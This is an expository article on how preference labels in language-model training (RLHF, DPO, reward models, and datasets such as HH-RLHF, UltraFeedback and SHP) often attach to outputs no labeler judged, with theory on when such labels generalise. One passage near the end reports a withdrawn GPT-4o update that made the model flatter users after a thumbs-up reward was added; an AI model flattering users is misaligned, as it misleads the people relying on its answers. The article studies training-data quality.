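# Feedback labels attached to outputs the labeler never saw

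## How a label comes to be attached to an output nobody judged

Developers train language models partly on feedback labels, which record that one output is better than another or that an answer is right or wrong. A labeler, the person or model whose judgement the label represents, reads some outputs and judges them, and training then makes outputs like the favoured ones more probable. This process assumes that the labeler judged the text the label is attached to, but in a good deal of current training the labeler judged some other text or none.

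A labeler compares two answers, A and B, that an old model wrote to the same question, and prefers A. Months later, developers training a new model sample its answer to that question, C, pair it with A in place of B, and leave A marked "better". The labeler never saw C. It might be worse than A, about as good, or right where A was wrong, and the training record would look the same in every case. A and B are a judged pair, meaning two outputs to one prompt that a labeler saw and compared. The mark on A against C is a carried-over label, meaning one that somebody gave to one text and developers kept after that text changed or, as here, after another text replaced it.

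The new model wrote C, so C is the kind of text on which the model's developers most want feedback, but nobody judged it.

### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset stores each comparison as a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. To learn a reward from such pairs, developers need a formula that connects comparisons to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every output a score r and lets the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

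P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns such a score. Developers fit it by minimising, over all the stored pairs,

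loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the network gives both outputs the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen output is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Each training step raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected output's score, and the changes are larger the further the rejected output is ahead. The formula doesn't depend on where the label came from, so if C is in the rejected slot, training lowers its score just as it would if the labeler had read C and disliked it.

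Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied an early version of the full pipeline to language models. They sampled four outputs per prompt from a version of GPT-2, asked people to pick the best, and fitted a reward model to the choices with a four-way version of the loss above. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a distribution over outputs. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training seeks to maximise

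average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The starting model, which most papers call the reference model, is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. KL measures how far the two models' distributions have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where r is valid. They saw from the outset that the reward model would be scoring text unlike the text people had judged.

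Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

best policy(y | x) = starting model(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, so computing it is hopeless in practice. The way round this, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through line by line, is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

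r(x, y) = β log [best policy(y | x) / starting model(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards on one prompt. The Z term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log sigmoid( β log [policy(chosen) / starting model(chosen)] − β log [policy(rejected) / starting model(rejected)] )

A DPO-trained policy gives each output an implicit reward, β log [policy(y | x) / starting model(y | x)]. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of C. Their implicit rewards are then about +0.07 and −0.07, so the policy, used as a reward model, gives A a 53% chance of being preferred to C. The loss constrains only the gap between the two rewards. As Lambert points out, the loss can fall even when the chosen output becomes less probable, provided the rejected one loses probability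 faster.

### Who wrote the text, and when the labels arrive

On-policy data are outputs that the current policy produced. All other outputs are off-policy, including those from people, other models, and earlier versions of the policy. Online training samples new outputs and obtains labels for them as it goes, while offline training uses a fixed dataset.

People confuse online feedback with on-policy training because the two often coincide. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined them separately in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* and gave each its own column in a comparison of methods, but every method they listed had both properties or neither. They noted that online training on off-policy text was possible but seldom done.

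Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, put generation and training on separate chips, so that the policy always trains on samples from a slightly older version of itself. To test how old the samples could be before training suffered, they had the policy write N mini-batches of 512 samples before updating on any of them, with N from 1 to 64. At N = 1 the data are on-policy, and at N = 64 the last update uses text from a policy 63 updates old. A reward model labels new batches throughout, so the run is online but mostly off-policy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, described asynchronous training as increasingly central to scaling post-training (the training that follows pretraining on raw text), and they tested a method on samples up to 128 steps out of date.

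*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch of outputs from the policy before DPO begins and then training on that fixed batch, so no judge is needed during the run. Its definition of on-policy includes pairs from "a recent checkpoint". Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which even the starting model's own outputs are on-policy only until the first update.

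*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the online/offline distinction as a matter of degree, measured by the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the samples. Refreshing after every update is fully online, and never refreshing is offline. The paper also tests intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. In the offline runs, the samples still came from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so these runs are quite different from training on text from an unrelated source. Other papers use "offline" for training on such text, so readers comparing results across papers need to check which meaning applies.

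### Routes to an unseen output

Any of these terms can apply whether or not someone judged the text. There are at least five ways a label can become attached to an output its labeler never saw.

The most familiar way is to use a reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a method that was gaining popularity because it needs no human annotation. It samples several outputs per prompt from the policy, often five, and scores them with a reward model. The highest-scoring output becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues did the same for open-ended requests, using prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The labelers behind such a model judged other texts earlier, so its scores on the new samples predict what they would have preferred.

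Developers can also reuse judged pairs from another model. In standard DPO, people compare samples from the starting model, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that in practice one would rather use a public preference dataset than collect a new one. If the model that produced the public pairs is unavailable, they first train the starting model to imitate the preferred outputs, which narrows the gap between its writing and the dataset's. Nothing in the record is false, since the labeler did compare the two texts in each pair and the label is right about them. But the labeler never saw the outputs the policy goes on to write, and the implicit reward for those outputs rests on judgments of another model's text. Some developers limit the gap by discarding old judgments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports keeping only recent batches of human annotations for the vision part of training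 and dropping those that had become too off-policy, for instance after a change of base model.

A third route produces assigned labels, which a rule sets according to the source of each output, without anyone comparing the texts. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, began with the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, in which GPT-4o scored answers from several strong models at a cost of roughly $10,000. They removed GPT-4o and, for every prompt, marked the answer from a model with 3 billion parameters as chosen and the answer from its sibling with 1.5 billion as rejected. They accepted that the smaller model would sometimes write the better answer. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller relative, again by rule. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also builds its pairs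 from model size.

The closest real example to A and C is in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026). For safety training, its developers tried pairing a human-written refusal, always chosen, with the model's own response, always rejected. They compared this with a second scheme, in which the chosen text was a refusal the model wrote itself under a system prompt. They adopted the second scheme because the human-written refusals were improbable text for the model, and training towards them made it refuse too much and lose other abilities. In both schemes a rule set the label, and only the author of the chosen text differed, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of authorship but not of judging.

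Labels are also kept when the labeled text is changed, usually by translation. *MuRating* (2025) trains a model to rate the quality of pretraining documents in many languages. The method computes preferences between pairs of English texts and applies them to the translated pairs, assuming that the probability of a preference stays about the same. The argument is that translation changes absolute scores more than it changes the order of two texts. That is plausible for pairs with a clear winner and less so for close ones. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a multilingual test of reward models, also kept English labels after translation, and its developers then showed a sample to native speakers.

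Even real rankings can track the source of an output. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) compared machine-translated outputs with ones a model wrote directly in the target language, and the translated outputs were ranked as the bad completions 91% of the time. This is close to a source confound, where a text's source predicts its label so well that nobody can tell whether the label reflects authorship or quality.

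The last route is to grade outputs against a reference answer, which someone wrote in advance and developers treat as correct or good. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues had the policy write several solutions to each problem and used a program to compare each final answer with the stored one. The program has to treat 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. A random correct solution became the chosen output and a random incorrect one the rejected output. Training skipped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, since they yielded no pair. Whoever wrote the stored answer saw none of these solutions. Still, the label depends on part of the output, its final answer, unlike a label assigned by model size.

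### Authorship against judgement

The table sorts these cases by who wrote the text and where its label came from. A pair that combines the policy's text with another writer's, such as A and C, goes in the policy's row because the policy's half is the one in doubt. Earlier versions of the policy count as other writers.

| | Labeler's own judgement | Learned model's score | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
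| **Policy's own text** | People compare the policy's samples during training, as in the online runs of Ziegler and colleagues; a language model compares each fresh pair, as in Guo and colleagues | A reward model scores fresh samples, as in the open-ended tasks of Lanchantin and colleagues | The opening case, A over C; a human-written refusal over the model's response, as in the *Index SLM Technical Report*; a solution graded against a reference answer |
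| **Others' text** | Reused judged pairs, as in Rafailov and colleagues; GPT-4o's scores in Tülu 3 | A fixed reward model scores samples from older versions of the policy, as in Noukhovitch and colleagues | A larger model's answer over a smaller one's, as in Geng and colleagues; an English label kept on a translated pair, as in *MuRating* |

The placement of labels from a language model that compares two outputs and picks one is debatable. They appear in the first column because they are supposed to record the model's choice, and the model was given both outputs. If developers present those choices as human preferences, the same labels belong in the second column.

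The top middle cell needs the most attention because people tend to read "on-policy" as "judged". In ordinary RLHF, the current policy generates the samples, and the original labeler has seen none of them. According to Guo and colleagues, the most common practice is to train a reward model on one model's outputs and then use it to label another's. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that its online run uses a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that its offline run trains on directly. Going online therefore added new training text but no new judgments from the labeler.

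Collecting human labels during training closes only part of this gap. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization work, people made 60,000 four-way choices, so they read at most 240,000 summaries, while the policy generated two million samples during reinforcement learning. In the offline version, people judged only the original model's text. In the online version, people kept judging the policy's new samples, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the choices came in, but the reward model still scored the two million samples.

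Guo and colleagues ran one comparison within the table's top row, changing only the column. Both versions used DPO on fresh samples from the policy, but one took its labels from the large language model PaLM 2-L, which compared every pair, and the other from a fixed reward model trained beforehand on AI feedback. With Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, the reward-model version won less than 30% of the time against the other. This is consistent with their earlier suspicion that a fixed reward model would assess the policy's outputs less well as those outputs changed. But the reward model may also have been a worse judge than PaLM 2-L on any text, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

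## What datasets and training reports say about who judged what

Developers usually describe how they made a preference dataset as a whole, but they often store little about each pair beyond the two texts and the label. Other researchers keep reusing the datasets below. In one, the labels came from a person's comparison, and in others they came from an AI judge's scores, a fixed rule or a count of votes.

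### A person compares two answers

Of these datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") is the closest to the textbook case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how it was collected in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and, at each of the model's turns, saw two possible responses and picked one. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the preferred text for that task is the response the worker passed over, which may still be bad.

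Models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all the responses in HH-RLHF, which has three batches. The first has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons between answers from one model, which behaved much like a plain language model prompted with examples of good assistant dialogue. The second has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. For these, the same model wrote several candidates, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first batch selected the ones to show. The third has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, about one in seven of the total, with responses from a series of RLHF-trained models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Anyone who trains a different model on HH-RLHF today is using real judgements, but mostly of responses that one model without RLHF training wrote in or before 2022.

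The workers' judgements were fairly rough. Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred responses containing links that didn't work. Workers also reported how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. Although the workers had read both responses, Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually poor.

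HH-RLHF also provides an early hint that who wrote a response matters separately from who judged it. In an example written entirely by people, Bai and colleagues' reward model scored a polished but subtly wrong answer far above an honest "I don't know". They suggested that this may have happened because the reward model had trained only on model-written responses.

### An AI judge's scores become pairs

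In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human labelers. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4, so GPT-4 sometimes graded its own answers.

GPT-4 gave two kinds of feedback. For the first, it received a prompt with all four answers and rated them all from 1 to 5 on one of four aspects of quality, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. For the second, it received one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

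DPO needs pairs, so users of the dataset have to convert the scores into pairs. The best-known conversion, which Hugging Face used to train Zephyr-7B, relies on the overall score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as labeling the highest-scoring answer chosen and a random one of the other three rejected. GPT-4 had read both answers in every pair, but the overall scores that set the label came from separate readings. Nobody compared the two answers, so these are not judged pairs by the strict definition.

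Cui and colleagues had some evidence that seeing several answers at once matters. They trained one reward model on the aspect ratings and another on the overall scores, then tested both on four sets of human comparisons. The two were about equally accurate on three sets, but on the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on aspect ratings was more accurate (65.2% versus 62.0%). They suggested, among other explanations, that seeing four answers at once helped GPT-4 apply a consistent standard and that separate aspects are easier to rate than overall quality. The experiment changed both things together, so it can't separate their effects.

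Some of the overall scores were also wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, was browsing the Zephyr pairs when it noticed chosen answers that had the top score of 10 but highly negative critiques. It traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. GPT-4 had read the right text and judged it harshly, but the stored score was wrong. The UltraFeedback team later corrected the scores in its own release, but this did not fix copies people had already made.

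Before the correction came out, Argilla built new pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings. The judge and the texts were the same in both versions, but the chosen answer changed in about half of all cases. The faulty scores can't account for that, since 2,000 examples are only about 3% of the prompts. Most of the change must come from ties, or from GPT-4's two sets of scores ranking different answers first.

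Argilla then trained a model, Notus-7B, on the new pairs and otherwise followed Zephyr's recipe. On the chat test AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.6%. On another test, MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. These differences are too small to rank the two datasets. Perhaps the answer marked as preferred is usually good in both datasets, even when it differs between them.

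Any conversion to a single label also settles questions that the judge left open. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single chosen-or-rejected label has to favour one of them. If developers average GPT-4's ratings, the averaging formula determines which one, rather than GPT-4. Users still clean up the resulting pairs three years on. *MAPES* (2026) kept 36,000 of 55,000 pairs after removing those that lacked ratings, were very long, or had a chosen answer with a lower score than the rejected one.

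Later papers that use UltraFeedback have also been unclear about who the judge was. *VPO* (2024) introduces the binarized version as a human preference dataset, though it later explains that GPT-4 supplied the scores. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the same pairs "human-labeled". *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) replaced GPT-4's labels with those of another model, PairRM, so that the same judge labeled its on-policy and off-policy data. This made the experiment fairer, but the same pairs of texts now exist with labels from two judges.

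UltraFeedback does at least identify the model behind each answer. To test whether text from weaker models could improve a stronger one, Geng and colleagues removed every answer from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They couldn't have done this with a dataset that stored only the texts and the label.

### A rule takes the judge's place

Nobody judged the answers in Intel's orca_dpo_pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, the chosen answer in each pair is from GPT-4 and the rejected answer is from LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. The label is completely confounded with the source, because it records only which model wrote each answer. GPT-4 presumably wrote the better answer most of the time, though not always. A model can fit these labels by learning any habit that GPT-4 has and LLaMA-13B lacks, whether or not the habit makes an answer better.

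Wang and colleagues describe this kind of pairing as common, with the chosen text typically coming from a more powerful model and the rejected text from a weaker one or from the model in training. For their own experiments, they built pairs like A over C in the opening example by keeping the chosen response from an existing dataset and using the target model's own output as the rejected one. They call the kept response "human-chosen", but for prompts from UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores determined which response was chosen.

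### Votes stand in for a comparison

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, takes its labels from Reddit. It has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 of the site's forums, and Reddit users wrote both comments in each pair. According to *VPO*, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. When two comments answer the same post, the later one counts as preferred if it has the higher score.

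Suppose one comment has a score of 10 and another, posted an hour later, has a score of 30. SHP labels the later comment "preferred" because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, SHP wouldn't use the pair, because the earlier comment's lead might reflect only its head start.

The main difficulty with using scores to compare two comments is that each vote applies to a single comment. Someone who upvoted one comment may never have scrolled down to the other, and the two scores may come from largely different groups of people. Comments that are already doing well also tend to appear near the top of the page, where more people see them and can vote. It's possible that none of the voters compared the two texts.

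*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses an AI judge on SHP and prompts it to pick the answer that would get more upvotes. The prompt mentions that people upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining as well as helpful, which fairly describes what the labels measure. Training a general assistant on these labels assumes that popularity on Reddit is close enough to quality.

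*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The study trained several families of models on growing amounts of data from different human sources. Models improved steadily with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human annotations, and did less well with HH-RLHF. With SHP, every family ended up below its untrained baseline. The paper gives the use of Reddit scores as a likely cause, but also notes that SHP's texts are forum comments, which pull a model away from the style of an assistant. Restricting the topics and filtering by score didn't close the gap in any family. The paper attributes this to the labels, but neither step turns forum comments into assistant responses, so authorship could still explain the gap.

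Votes are still used as labels, now on a much larger scale. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements, which they call "found" rather than "elicited" because nobody asked a rater to compare anything. The judgements include upvotes on jokes, decisions to accept or reject conference papers, and prizes. These differ in what the judge is likely to have seen. A conference has to decide on every paper submitted, whereas a joke can get few upvotes because few people saw it. Spangher and colleagues look for influences like this from outside the text, including the time of day it was posted.

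### Forty sources in one collection

Developers of reward models now combine dozens of public datasets. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources into the SynPref-40M collection. In over 99% of the samples, language models had written the prompt, the responses or both. The team first tried to sample new responses to the old prompts but found this too expensive at this scale, so they kept the existing texts and worked on the labels.

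People helped check a group of fewer than a million pairs, which included every pair originally labeled by humans. Annotators saw the conversation, both responses and notes from a language model, including a guideline for judging that pair. They could consult search engines and other models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models judged the remaining pairs in this group, with the two responses in random order and similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The guideline seems to have come from a model that received the pair with its old label, so that label may have influenced the instructions for checking it.

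Liu and colleagues also measured how much the information and tools given to annotators matter. They had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs, then trained a reward model on each set, starting from an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 with the notes, and by 3.2 with the full protocol, including outside tools. All three sets would normally be described as "human-annotated".

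No person checked the other 39 million or so pairs. A reward model from the first stage assessed each one, and the existing label stayed if the model gave it a better than even chance of being right. Otherwise, a group of language models made a new judgement. About 5 million pairs passed a further filter, which used a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and kept their old labels with no new annotation. Many of these pairs therefore still have their original label, which only reward models have checked.

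The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. For one experimental model, the team took pairs from the discarded pool, swapped "chosen" and "rejected", and added them to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The swapped labels evidently helped, though the team acknowledges that it never rigorously checked the discarded pool. If a labeler compared the two texts in a swapped pair, the new label reverses that labeler's judgement.

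In an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million pairs with their original, unchecked labels gave no improvement over a reward model trained only on the initial set, while adding checked pairs kept helping. Checking both corrects labels and removes difficult pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

### What developers disclose

The recent open recipe for Tülu 3 follows the same pattern as UltraFeedback, with the answer GPT-4o scored highest as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. It covered 271,000 prompts, as Geng and colleagues report, and GPT-4o's scores cost less than four cents per prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, so human labels for the same prompts would cost at least $271,000.

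The Allen Institute for AI used a method that required even less work for Olmo 3, a leading open model released in late 2025. For much of the preference data, it followed Geng and colleagues' rule, assigning the "chosen" label to answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the "rejected" label to answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

When a dataset is released openly, other researchers can check its labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five public datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 pairs. In four of the five, it agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. Agreement was higher on the fifth, which consists entirely of code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. The disagreements are not necessarily labeling errors, because the reward model also makes mistakes and was trained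 on a mixture of preference datasets that may overlap with the ones it was checking.

Outsiders can seldom do even this much for the large closed laboratories. Djuhera and colleagues note that most leading models are trained on preference pairs that their developers don't disclose, often because of licensing or intellectual property. Lambert writes that these laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. HH-RLHF is a partial exception, but it dates from 2022 and shows little about how Anthropic trains its models now.

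In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It said the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A user who rates an answer has normally seen it, whereas a Reddit voter may not have seen the losing comment. But the ChatGPT user usually has no second answer to compare it with, and may not know whether the first is accurate. A thumbs-up is a judgement of one text, and developers need a rule for combining ratings to turn it into a preference between two. OpenAI didn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward.

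### A provenance record

A short record of each pair's origin would remove most of the uncertainty described here. The table shows such a record for a judged pair from the first helpfulness batch of HH-RLHF and for an assigned pair from orca_dpo_pairs, based on public information about each dataset.

| Field | Judged pair (HH-RLHF) | Assigned pair (orca_dpo_pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| **Author of the chosen text** | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, before RLHF | GPT-4 |
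| **Author of the rejected text** | The same model | LLaMA-13B |
| **Judge** | A crowdworker, who also wrote the user's side of the conversation | None |
| **What the judge saw** | The conversation so far and both responses | Nothing |
| **Instructions or rule** | Choose the more helpful and honest response | GPT-4's answer is always the chosen one |
| **Date of the label** | 2022 or earlier; no date for the single pair | No date for the single pair |
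| **Later changes** | Anthropic discarded the strength of the preference | No history attached to the pair |

Nearly everything in the table comes from descriptions of whole datasets. For individual pairs, public datasets most often lack the date, the judge's identity, the exact instructions and the history of changes. The author of each text is often missing too, though UltraFeedback shows that it's easy to store. Djuhera and colleagues complain that most of the datasets they studied lack detailed annotations for each sample, and that some don't even indicate how much better the chosen answer is.

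Djuhera and colleagues rereleased all five datasets with each pair's task type, difficulty, prompt quality and reward-model scores. Liu and colleagues keep a file that credits the source of each dataset in SynPref-40M. This recent documentation helps users choose data, but they could not tell from it whether a labeler had compared the two texts in a pair.

The history of changes matters most for a pair like A over C. Its record would list the original labeler as the judge, A and B as the texts the labeler saw, and the replacement of B with C as a later change.

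## What theory says a label can tell us about an unseen output

Given some assumptions about labelers and networks, one can work out mathematically whether the judgement of A and B supports any prediction about C, and what a reward model learns if developers train it on A over C anyway. Even a complete provenance record would not answer these questions. The answers are much more encouraging for pairs a labeler judged than for labels a rule assigned.

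### When it doesn't matter who wrote the judged texts

Suppose the labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward, r\*. If r\* puts A 1 point ahead of B, the labeler prefers A 73% of the time. Over many labels on this pair, a reward model that gives A a chance p of winning has an average loss of

−0.73 log p − 0.27 log(1 − p)

The loss for A and B is smallest when p is 0.73, so their best-fitting scores also differ by 1. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so r\* minimises the loss on all of them at once. Pairs that appear more often in the dataset carry more weight in the total loss, but r\* still minimises it.

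If a labeler judges only the text, authorship affects only which pairs appear in the dataset and how often. A weak model and a strong model write different texts, so they produce different pairs, but the labeler will prefer text A to text B equally often whichever model wrote them.

The result also requires that the reward class, the set of scoring functions the network can represent, contains r\*, and that every pair of outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. With unlimited labels, the best-fitting reward is then r\* plus a constant for each prompt, which does not affect any comparison.

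Off-policy text therefore doesn't introduce bias by itself. It can still be inefficient, because learning the difference between two good answers may take a great many labels when the dataset is full of clumsy ones.

The same logic applies to DPO. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the labeler's, among those its policy can express, with each pair weighted by how often the labeler compared it. If one of those implicit rewards is the true reward, DPO finds it whatever the weights are.

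The condition on pairs is stricter than necessary, because a chain of judged pairs is enough. Suppose the labeler prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to another answer, D, 73% of the time. Each gap is 1 point, so A is 2 points ahead of D, and the labeler would prefer A to D 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them. But the chain has to include the output in question, and in the opening example no labeler has compared C with anything. Any prediction about C has to be based on its resemblance to texts that a labeler did judge.

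### The pair as a treatment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use the theory of causal inference to set out what that resemblance has to involve. A doctor who gives a patient one drug sees its effect, but not the effect a different drug would have had. In preference learning, the pair of outputs is the treatment and the label is the outcome. Each labeler has a potential label for every pair they might have seen, written L(x; y, y′) for outputs y and y′ to prompt x. The dataset contains the label for the pair they did see, and the reward model has to predict the rest.

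The framework allows the two outputs to come from different sources, such as a base model and a policy that the researcher controls. It needs three assumptions instead.

Consistency means that the stored label is the labeler's potential label for the stored pair. An ordinary comparison trivially satisfies this condition, but a carried-over label violates it. In the opening example, the labeler supplied L(x; A, B), but the record lists it as L(x; A, C). An assigned label departs further from consistency, since no labeler responded to any pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider only labels from people who saw both outputs, so their results don't extend to either kind of label, however much data the developers have.

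Unconfoundedness means that the pair of texts a labeler receives is unrelated to how that labeler would judge it. It concerns who scores the texts rather than what they contain. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also like more technical answers. A reward model trained on both groups may then score technical answers higher on specialised questions because experts like such answers, rather than because the answers suit the questions.

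HH-RLHF has a version of this problem, because the workers who judged harmlessness also wrote the provocative prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a copy of the dataset with synthetic labels added, so that every pair had both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label. They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the labeler's objective as well as the text. When the objective always matched the prompt type during training, all three were right just under 55% of the time on mismatched combinations, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness. Accuracy improved with more mismatched examples in the training data.

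Positivity means that every possible prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing. Text can't realistically meet this requirement, since nearly all possible answers will never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features of the text instead. They first assume latent sufficiency, meaning that the reward depends on a text only through a limited set of features, such as correctness, length and tone. They then require latent positivity, meaning that every combination of those features has some chance of occurring in the judged pairs. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the expected label for an unseen pair equals the average label over judged pairs with the same features.

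So a judgement of A and B can support a prediction about C if the judged data include texts with C's combination of features. In another of the paper's examples, complete answers usually run long, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. If an old model rarely wrote such answers and the new policy writes them constantly, the old judgements are a poor guide to the new policy even if every label is correct.

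Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimated the size of the effect in an experiment with UltraFeedback. They defined the true reward as one quarter of GPT-4's rating for truthfulness plus three quarters of its rating for following instructions. They labeled pairs using this reward, hid the ratings from the reward models, and built training sets in which the two ratings were more or less strongly correlated. They then tested the models on new pairs, some with the same correlation as in training and some with a negative one.

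| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed on familiar data but fell by nearly 7 points on the unfamiliar pairs. A developer who checked a reward model only on held-out pairs from the same dataset would have seen almost no change. The correlation between these features across UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

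Every combination was possible in each of these training sets, so the reward models could in principle have recovered with enough data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The bigger practical difficulty is probably that nobody has a full list of the features that matter to labelers, so nobody can check that the judged data cover them.

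### Correct labels and a wrong reward

A small example shows how badly a reward can go wrong with perfectly good labels. Suppose labelers care only about length, and their true reward for an answer of L words is

r\*(L) = −((L − 200) / 100)²

The ideal answer has 200 words and a reward of 0. An old model wrote the judged answers, which are all either 100 or 150 words long. Their true rewards are −1 and −0.25 respectively, so the longer answer beats the shorter one 68% of the time.

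Suppose we fit a reward that is linear in length. To predict that labelers choose the longer answer 68% of the time, it must rise by 0.75 over 50 words, or 0.015 per word. It then matches the labelers' choice rate exactly, so no reward of any kind could have a lower loss on these pairs. If we set its constant so that it matches the true reward on the judged answers, it scores a 400-word answer at −0.25 + 250 × 0.015 = 3.5, while the true reward is −4. The learned reward predicts that labelers would choose a 400-word answer over a 150-word one 98% of the time, but they would choose it about 2% of the time.

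Part of the problem is that the judged pairs don't determine the shape of the reward. Letting the reward curve would not have fixed this by itself, because the formula aL + bL² fits those pairs equally well with a = 0.015 and b = 0, which is the straight line, and with a = 0.04 and b = −0.0001, which is the truth up to a constant. Comparisons between 150-word and 300-word answers would distinguish the two, because labelers prefer the shorter answer 68% of the time, while the straight line predicts that they would usually prefer the longer one.

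The other is that the true reward isn't linear. More judgements can't fix this, and the learned reward depends on which model wrote the judged texts. If another model had written answers of 250 and 300 words, the same labelers would have preferred the shorter ones, and the same method would have learned a reward of −0.015 per word.

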